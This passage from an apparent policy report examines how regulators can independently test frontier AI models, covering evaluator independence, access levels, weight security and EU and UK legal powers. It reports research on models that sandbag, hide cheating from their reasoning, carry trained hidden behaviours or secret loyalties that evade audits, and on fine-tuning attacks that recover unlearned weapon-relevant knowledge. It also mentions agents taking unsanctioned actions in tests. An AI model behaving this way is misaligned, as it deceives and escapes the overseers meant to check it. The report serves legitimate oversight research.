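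| | Skilled person review | EDPB pool | Independent expert under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the expert | Usually the firm, with the regulator's approval | The EDPB | The Commission |
| Who pays | The firm | The EDPB | Presumably the Commission |
| Typical product | An investigation of one firm | Tools, guidance or training for many authorities | An evaluation of one company's model |
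| Main limitation | The expert may want more work from the firm | Small projects with little capacity for a large investigation | Few experts without ties to companies |

The EDPB's experts have less reason to please the firm because it doesn't pay them. Their tools can also help every authority, whereas a skilled person review mostly produces knowledge about one firm. But tools such as a website checker don't help a national authority much unless its staff learn to use them and can interpret the output. The British system is better suited to a large investigation, if the regulator can pick the expert and judge the report.

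The AI Office could use the tender for shared tests and bill companies for individual evaluations, though this would probably require new legislation.

### Evaluators hired by the companies

AI companies also hire outside evaluators. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice expects companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. If the evaluators are good, the AI Office can use their reports and do fewer tests of its own. But the company chooses the evaluators and can replace them.

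California has begun to regulate this market. *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful models, and whether to define an adequate audit.

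Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who supported both laws, described the main objection to the present arrangement. Evaluators had told her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". An evaluator can please a company without falsifying anything, by choosing a less demanding scenario, stopping elicitation early or describing an alarming result in mild language. Readers would struggle to detect any of these.

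Banning payments would not remove all the pressure on evaluators. A nonprofit that accepts no fee may still need the company's permission to see its next model, and researchers build their careers on such access. One counterargument is that companies also gain from a credible test, since customers and insurers may ignore one from an evaluator known for leniency. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits, hopes demand from business customers and insurers could push companies towards them without a legal requirement. That seems more plausible for everyday failures, which customers notice, than for a rare catastrophe.

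### Accreditation, pooled fees and assignment

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Because the clearinghouse would make the assignments, a company could not choose a lenient auditor or punish a strict one by withholding the next contract.

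Accreditation alone addresses competence better than bias. The AI Office is developing something similar to accreditation for the evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Office proposed scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants supported the general idea but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) specified that the workshop did not concern experts whom the Commission appoints under its own powers.

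Scoring evaluators could help companies choose sound ones and make it embarrassing to choose bad ones. But a single score could mislead, because an organisation with excellent biologists may be poor at testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Scores based on published work would also underrate evaluators whose best work is confidential. The Office could reduce these problems by scoring each field separately and asking evaluators to test a model whose abilities the Office already knows.

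Peer review is another check. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that members of the AI Office's network had reviewed outside evaluations at a workshop, to inform future rules on conducting such evaluations. Other evaluators can spot weak methods that a generalist official would miss, but they may be competitors of those they review, or reluctant to criticise someone who will later review them.

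Pooled fees break the direct link between a company's payment and an evaluator's finding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund with an independent operator, clear criteria for assessors and a rule that two people check important work. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran. Companies can threaten to leave an opt-in fund if they dislike the results. A compulsory fee would remove that threat but would require a law.

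Having a regulator assign evaluators probably does most to protect their independence, and a field experiment in India gives some evidence that this works when combined with other safeguards. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

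The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone contributed. The checks were also easier than they would be for AI. A second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas a second AI evaluator might get a different score by using better prompts or more tokens. A clearinghouse would need its own technical staff to tell whether scores differed for legitimate reasons like these or because a test was biased.

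Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of candidates. With only two qualified evaluators in a field, each company could soon learn to work with both, and the regulator could hardly suspend either. Partly for this reason, the Federation of American Scientists wants fees to support new firms. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, also recommended more investment in training auditors and red-teamers. Neither the fees nor the training would produce experienced evaluators quickly.

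The problem becomes more serious if evaluators work inside a company for months. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's AI Office published a *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. They could learn how the company tests its models and notice omissions that a short visit would miss, but they would also get to know the people they were assessing. The Office is considering cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. Rotation limits personal attachments, but each replacement needs time to learn the company's systems, and a small field may soon run out of replacements.

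## What testers can learn from outputs, internals and weights

An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see parts of a model that outsiders rarely reach. Most outside testers have black-box access, which means they can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and white-box access opens up everything, including the weights. Deeper access lets testers answer more questions, but it also increases what a thief could steal or a careless tester could leak, so a regulator needs to know which questions it is asking before deciding what access to request.

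### From the public interface to the full weights

Testers can use the public version of a model to learn what an ordinary customer could get it to do with its safeguards on, but they may learn much less about the underlying model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a page of test results, compares the Chinese developer's new model with its rivals. In one coding test, a rival called Claude Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, presumably because its safeguards passed the work to another model. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Claude Fable 5's score. Testers also can't use the public version to find dangers before a model is released.

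Testers can use a helpful-only model to tell whether the public version fails a task because it can't do it or because it refuses to. Suppose the public version completes 2 of 40 practice break-ins and the helpful-only version completes 18. The safeguards then account for 16 of the public version's 38 failures, and the other 22 exercises were apparently too hard for the model. If the company also lets testers switch its filters on and off, they can find out which safeguard caused those 16 failures.

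Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read it may learn how a model reached a result, for example whether it misunderstood an exercise, gave up early or deliberately did badly (known as sandbagging). Companies often show customers only a summary, so testers have to ask for the full text. Even then, a harmless-looking transcript is weak evidence that the model behaved well, because models often leave their cheating out of their written reasoning.

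Token probabilities let testers measure how likely a model is to give an answer that is too rare to turn up in a sample. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If the four tokens of a dangerous answer have probabilities of 20%, 5%, 10% and 10%, the model will give that answer once in 10,000 attempts on average. A tester with these probabilities can calculate that rate almost immediately, while someone who could only sample answers would need about 30,000 attempts without seeing it to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a break-in can succeed in countless ways, so testers still have to run break-in exercises.

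Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Testers may be able to use them to tell whether the model has detected something it doesn't mention in its output, such as that it is being tested. Testers can record activations while the model gives honest answers and while it follows an instruction to deceive, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. However, the probe may have learned to detect the word "deceive" in the instructions rather than deception.

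Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a small number of examples. It lets testers investigate what the model could do if someone with modest resources altered it, and whether the developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Some companies already offer fine-tuning as a service, so testers can do it without seeing the weights. They have to limit the training, or they may teach the model a new skill and mistake it for a hidden one.

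Testers who have the full weights can invent their own training methods, disable parts of the model to see which ones produce a behaviour, and rerun exactly the same model years later. An enforcement body could use its copy to check a disputed finding after the company has withdrawn the model.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues say testers need access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

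| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, full reasoning, helpful-only version, control over filters | Token probabilities, fine-tuning on the testers' own data | Activations, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts |
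| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Release decisions that depend on the result |

Information from a developer can change how testers interpret a result. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement was of some use, but a tester with the internal transcripts could have checked whether OpenAI's own tests were sound.

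Practice has often fallen short of even the first level. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Extra access can partly make up for lost time, since token probabilities give precise results from fewer runs, but a week is too short for testers to build a new method around activations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

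The levels are not yet a common standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but places the full reasoning text at level 2. A company could therefore promise "level 1 access" and withhold something the tester expected. A regulator would do better to list each item it wants.

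### Whether deeper access finds more

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, sets out the case against relying on outputs alone. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than any the testers find.

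Che, Casper and colleagues compared the two kinds of access directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight methods to make it "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon. With one version published by other researchers, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights.

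The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives about 25%. For each unlearning method, it shows the version that best balanced removing biology knowledge with preserving general ability.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
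| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the dangerous knowledge, but one who could alter the model would have found most of it still there. The last method held up much better, but it left the model barely able to write fluently, so few developers would want to use it.

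The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The model could hardly have learned a whole field of biology from so little training, so the attacks probably restored access to knowledge still in the weights.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, AISI researchers then supplied a prompt attack they had kept secret from the colleagues who built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks could extract, but the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

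The best attack on the original model's internals added only one point to its score, compared with five for the best prompt attack. That model had unlearned nothing, so testers who already have a helpful-only model may gain much less from fine-tuning than testers facing a model whose developer claims to have removed an ability. The experiment also covered only one family of small models, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights.

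Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less to recover. In October 2026, AISI's *Blog* reported that this worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An office that wants to run such tests doesn't have to write every attack itself, because *TamperBench* (2026) provides a toolkit of attacks, defences and scoring methods. It measures general ability as well as harmful answers, so testers can tell when an attack has removed a model's refusals but also made it incompetent.

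The evidence on activations is more mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and up to ten guesses at the behaviour, and repeated each investigation 16 times. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

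The best tools needed no access to internals and used a second AI model to write a varied batch of inputs. Success rose to 58.0% when the agent could make the tested model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, 53.2% when it could make the model write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it could dictate the first words of the model's answer. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but lowered it slightly on those with the strongest training against confession. One tool that altered activations to make the model more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

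Those three tools are black-box in the sense that testers see only text, but an ordinary chat service doesn't offer them. A regulator would have to ask the company for them, and the company should agree to that much more readily than to sharing weights.

The agent's lack of skill may explain some of the white-box tools' poor results. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. Human specialists might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models. They also note that researchers deliberately trained narrow behaviours into the AuditBench models, which may make these models easier to investigate than one that developed a bad tendency by itself.

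Prompting can also fail completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to serve a particular party's interests in certain situations. Five prompting techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what would trigger it. Detection improved modestly once the auditors also knew whom the model served, which a regulator would rarely know in advance. That result doesn't establish that deeper access would have succeeded, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to think it might. In controlled tests, fine-tuning a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours without the trigger. The researchers say the method still needs comparison with other ways of auditing.

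Regulators have a strong case for fine-tuning access when they need to know whether a model still has a dangerous ability beneath a safeguard. It is too early to assume that studying activations reveals more about hidden tendencies than varied, well-designed prompts do.

### Using the weights without holding them

Testers can use all these methods without their own copy of the weights. The company can keep the model on its servers and provide an interface through which testers request token probabilities, record activations or start a fine-tuning run. However, testers can do only what the interface allows, and they may have to wait for the company's engineers to add a new method. They also have to trust that the interface is running the right model. They can partly check this by recording token probabilities for a fixed set of prompts and comparing them with those from the released version.

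A second option is for testers to work at the company's offices, on its machines, where they can have white-box access while the company stops files from leaving the building. But the regulator would have to load its confidential tests onto computers the company controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but the company could use the same logs to see what the regulator was looking for. It might then train its next model to pass those tests.

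A secure enclave could let a regulator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the tests. The enclave is an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The company sends encrypted weights and the regulator sends encrypted tests. Before either side releases its decryption key, the processor produces a signed record of the software inside the enclave, and both sides check that it is the program they agreed on. The program then runs the tests and releases only the results both sides agreed to share.

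Enclaves are not yet a routine solution. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become easier to operate and more efficient for very large computations. Elicitation adds to the work because testers constantly change their prompts and software after reading transcripts, and both sides may have to approve each new version. The results can also reveal secrets if they are too detailed. Hurel and colleagues include side-channel attacks among the risks of access to computing infrastructure. In these attacks, someone infers protected data from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

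The signed record also does not prove that the company supplied the model its customers use, since the company could have loaded a weaker version. To rule that out, the regulator would need a separately obtained digital fingerprint of the deployed weights to compare with the weights in the enclave.

### The security objection

Companies have good reason to resist giving a regulator their models' weights, because the weights could be stolen from it. A thief could run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals, and nobody could recall the copies. If the model is good at hacking, the theft would endanger the public the regulator is meant to protect, as well as the company's investment.

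The risk grows with every additional copy. Suppose each organisation holding a model's weights has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year. With ten independent holders, the chance that at least one loses them that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A regulator that kept the weights of several companies' models in one place would also be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

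Such a leak has happened before. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute this to a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection, so vetting the recipients would not have been enough to prevent it.

A May 2026 paper includes a matrix of access types and security risks, based on three workshops and contributions from 39 experts. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that an attack is likely.

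| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Altering internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

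Black-box access carries some risk of theft too, because someone can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. Companies already accept a similar risk when they sell access to customers, though testers may see a more dangerous version of the model.

The matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, with a high rating for theft. That rating makes most sense for weights, which a thief can copy and run. Activations for a few thousand prompts, received through an interface, are much less valuable. Some risk remains, because researchers have worked out part of a commercial model from the data its interface returned. Even so, the rating is a stronger reason to deny testers a copy of the weights than to stop them from studying activations.

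Google supported the RUSI project, and experts from leading AI companies took part in the workshops. Those companies have a commercial interest in limiting access, although the paper argues against blanket restrictions and calls for more outside testing. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also left out open-weight models and access by government regulators, so the matrix is only a starting point for an enforcement body.

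Many of the paper's precautions would suit a regulator, including logins that expire automatically, physical security keys and machines that block files from being copied off them. Others, such as non-compete clauses, make sense for a private evaluator but not for a public authority. A government may have security-cleared staff and protected buildings that a small nonprofit lacks, but it may also attract more attention from foreign intelligence services.

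The security objection is weakest for methods that leave the weights with the company. A regulator can use a helpful-only model to measure dangerous abilities, and a company-hosted fine-tuning service to check whether the developer has really removed a dangerous ability. It would need its own copy of the weights mainly if it had reason to distrust the company's interface or wanted to preserve evidence. The regulator's legal powers determine whether it can insist on any of this access.

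### Open weights and the Kimi K3 assessment

When a developer publishes the weights, testers no longer have to negotiate for them or worry about losing them. Fine-tuning also becomes an essential test, because anyone who downloads the model can do it. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. Yet Che and colleagues point out that Meta did not report any such tampering tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3.

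In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and up to four days before it was due to publish the weights. The institutes therefore seem to have used a hosted version. If this was the version open to ordinary customers, they needed no special permission from Moonshot. They ran only some of their tests because of the model's "hosting setup". The assessment shows how quickly governments can test a publicly available model, but it was probably a black-box test.

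Its main exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choosing, which the strongest models did for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The institutes had switched off system-level safeguards on the closed US models, so the comparison was of the models' capabilities rather than their tendency to refuse.

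Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, is a clearer example of testing that doesn't depend on the developer. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights were already public, and AISI didn't run either model through its developer's own service. When the DeepSeek model refused a task, AISI tried again a few times. AISI found that the two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

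Running a model still takes expensive hardware, even when its weights are free. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, take up about 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* page lists eight of the company's GB300 processors as its test hardware. Such a machine probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, though an office can rent one if it is willing to run its tests on someone else's computers.

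Fine-tuning can take far more memory. Standard methods for training every weight need roughly 12 bytes per weight to hold the weights, the proposed changes and a running record of earlier changes. For Kimi K3, that is about 34 terabytes, or 24 times the size of the stored model. Testers can avoid most of this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA was one of the two fine-tuning attacks that worked so well in the experiment by Che and colleagues. However, someone still has to adapt it to a model of this size.

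The staff also have to set up the model correctly. Kimi K3, for example, requires the user's software to send back the model's earlier reasoning with every new message. An engineer who sent back only the answers might get lower scores in long hacking exercises and mistake the setup error for a weakness in the model. A sensible first step is to rerun some of the developer's published tests and look for large differences in the scores. Even an experienced team may miss some of a model's abilities. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models it tested and thought its results were probably slightly too low.

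A new office can train its staff in white-box methods on open-weight models before any company gives it access to the internals of a closed one. The best open-weight models are now capable enough to make this practice realistic. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights became public in November, roughly matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

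## Voluntary access, legal powers and usable evidence

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but AISI and CAISSI can access a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees. In April 2026, AISI tested one of Anthropic's Mythos models, which have relaxed safeguards and are available only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although it gave access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

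*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes the access AISI had been getting. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. AISI can still find problems after a launch, but by then the safeguards it wants to improve are already in use. It could have tested Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, as an ordinary customer. But Fable 5.1 blocks some work that Mythos 5.1 will do, so the results would probably have understated the model's hacking ability.

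Anthropic has not explained its decision. One possible reason is that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs during AISI's tests in July. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. Anthropic then paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened its containment. The model's restricted distribution is a weaker explanation because, as Ticong points out, Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations but still let AISI test it.

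### American review before British testing

By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and had run more than 40 evaluations. The US government's review of new models under a June 2026 executive order is also voluntary.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

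If the official was right, the policy doesn't always shut AISI out. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. AISI may only have to wait for the American review to finish, though that would still leave it less time for testing. If a company finishes a model three weeks before launch and the review takes two weeks, AISI has one week left, barely enough for the 350 hacking attempts in the earlier example, which took 6.1 days. If the review takes all three weeks, AISI has no time to test the model before launch.

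The US government can also pressure a company that declines a voluntary test. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. According to IT Pro, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute. AISI has no comparable leverage, and the AI Office had none before August. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June. The prospect of the EU's new powers may have contributed to that agreement, though people outside the talks cannot confirm this.

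### The British debate on a legal duty

On 8 July, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach. He also defended the voluntary system, noting that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Two months later, AISI did not receive Anthropic's newest model before its release.

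The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the government will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when public testers judge a model more dangerous than the company does. Among other remedies, it proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but think its reliance on the companies' goodwill threatens the way it works.

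On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including those with open weights, before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a British law might lead them to withhold products from Britain, including some it needs to defend itself.

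Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because a company that left Britain to avoid burdensome rules would give up a much smaller market than if it left the EU. But letting AISI run tests for a week or two before launch is a fairly light burden for a company that already does this for CAISI. American policy is a harder problem. If the US government forbade a company to share a model and British law required it, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain. A British statute would therefore help much more when a company is reluctant than when the US government is the obstacle.

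Legal powers could also make companies more guarded with AISI if the researchers they share information with could start a case against them. Companies have given AISI information that a statute might not cover, such as early safeguards and internal security details. One solution is to give the powers to a separate body. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, an independent research group has proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. AISI could then keep its voluntary relationships, though companies would still wonder what it passed on to the regulator.

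According to Smith's UnHerd commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), in October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The proposal is compatible with Reynolds's position if ministers want to use the power in particular cases but not to require every developer to submit every model. For general rules, they are looking to an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Their plans include common technical standards and independent verification.

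Any such law would have to define what a company must provide. As eWeek notes, testing a model alone is different from testing an agent with tools, credentials and network access. A company could comply with a loosely worded requirement by providing only the model, without tools, over a slow connection.

### What the Commission can demand

The EU has specified more of these details than Britain has. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can require the provider to give access. Under Article 93, the Commission can order the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

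Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that these powers also apply to companies based in the US, and that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission's procedural rules, lists the kinds of access the Commission may request. They include access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can also request every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, so it would have to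 lift a rate limit that made the planned tests impossible.

The access still has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Office could justify fine-tuning access more easily than getting its own copy of the weights, because fewer questions require a copy. A provider could challenge a demand as excessive in the EU's courts, and the Commission's lawyers would then need engineers to explain why a less intrusive method would not have worked.

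Regulators also need to arrange a fast enough connection in advance. In the earlier example, ten attempts at each of 70 exercises needed up to 35 billion tokens. Using that many in seven days requires about 3.5 million tokens a minute, day and night. If staff spend the first three days on elicitation, they have four days left for the final runs and need 6.1 million tokens a minute.

The delay in each response also matters. In a long exercise, an agent may take 1,000 steps, each depending on the last. If the company's service takes 30 seconds to respond, one attempt lasts more than eight hours, compared with less than an hour and a half at five seconds. Running many attempts at once raises the total number of tokens per minute but doesn't make each attempt faster. An access decision therefore needs to specify the overall volume and the longest acceptable delay.

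The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the company from using its logs to learn the tests. But in a later dispute, the only record of the test will be the Commission's own, and the company may suggest that officials left out inconvenient runs. The Office could address this by computing a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test and depositing the fingerprint with an independent body, so that anyone could later check that nobody had altered the log. Switching off the logs also makes it harder for the company to notice a theft, which gives the Office another reason to monitor its evaluators closely.

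### From the first question to a fine

The table shows an ordinary case. The requirements in the last column follow in practice from the legal steps, and only some are written in the law.

| Stage | What happens | What technical staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The AI Office asks about the company's internal tests and safeguards | Precise questions and a dated note of each answer |
| Information request | The Commission demands documents by a deadline | Knowledge of what a complete set of test records contains |
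| Access decision | The Commission specifies the access, its purpose and the deadline | A finished test plan, with the reason for each kind of access |
| Evaluation | Officials or appointed experts run the tests | Full logs, test code, exact settings and proof of which model they tested |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission tells the company what it thinks went wrong | A link from every claim to the runs that support it |
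| Reply | The company has at least 21 days to respond, and its outside experts can see the file | Staff and computers ready to rerun disputed tests |
| Fine | The Commission adopts a decision, which the company can appeal | Records that people who did not run the test can follow |

Structured dialogue is optional, and the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. Much of the technical work may therefore be finished by the time the public hears of an investigation.

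An information request needs to be specific to be useful. If the Office asks a company to "describe its approach to elicitation", the company can truthfully send a few pages of generalities. The Office would do better to ask, for each evaluation, how many attempts the model had at each exercise, what the token cap was and how the company counted cheating. It should also request the logs of every run, including discarded ones. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine, but the Office can hardly prove that an answer is incomplete unless it specified what the answer had to include.

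At the evaluation stage, staff should assume that the company will try to reproduce their results, and that the Office may be unable to defend even a correct result if it rests on too few attempts. Suppose the Office records 12 successes in 40 attempts at an exercise (30%), and the company reruns the test and gets 6 in 40 (15%). The company will argue that the official figure is double the true one. But the standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or 9.2 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. With 400 attempts on each side, the standard error falls to 2.9 points, and the same gap would mean that something differed between the tests, such as the model version or the prompts. The two sides could then look for the difference.

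The company's reply can be up to 50 pages, with no more than 4,700 characters a page. Evidence goes in annexes, which don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a company could attach a complete set of new test results. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission's evaluators have to read and check whatever arrives, so they need to keep some time and computing power free after the findings go out.

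The company can't see the file before it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full, unredacted file, on condition that they don't share it with the company and use it only for the case. None may be employees of the company. If one takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission.

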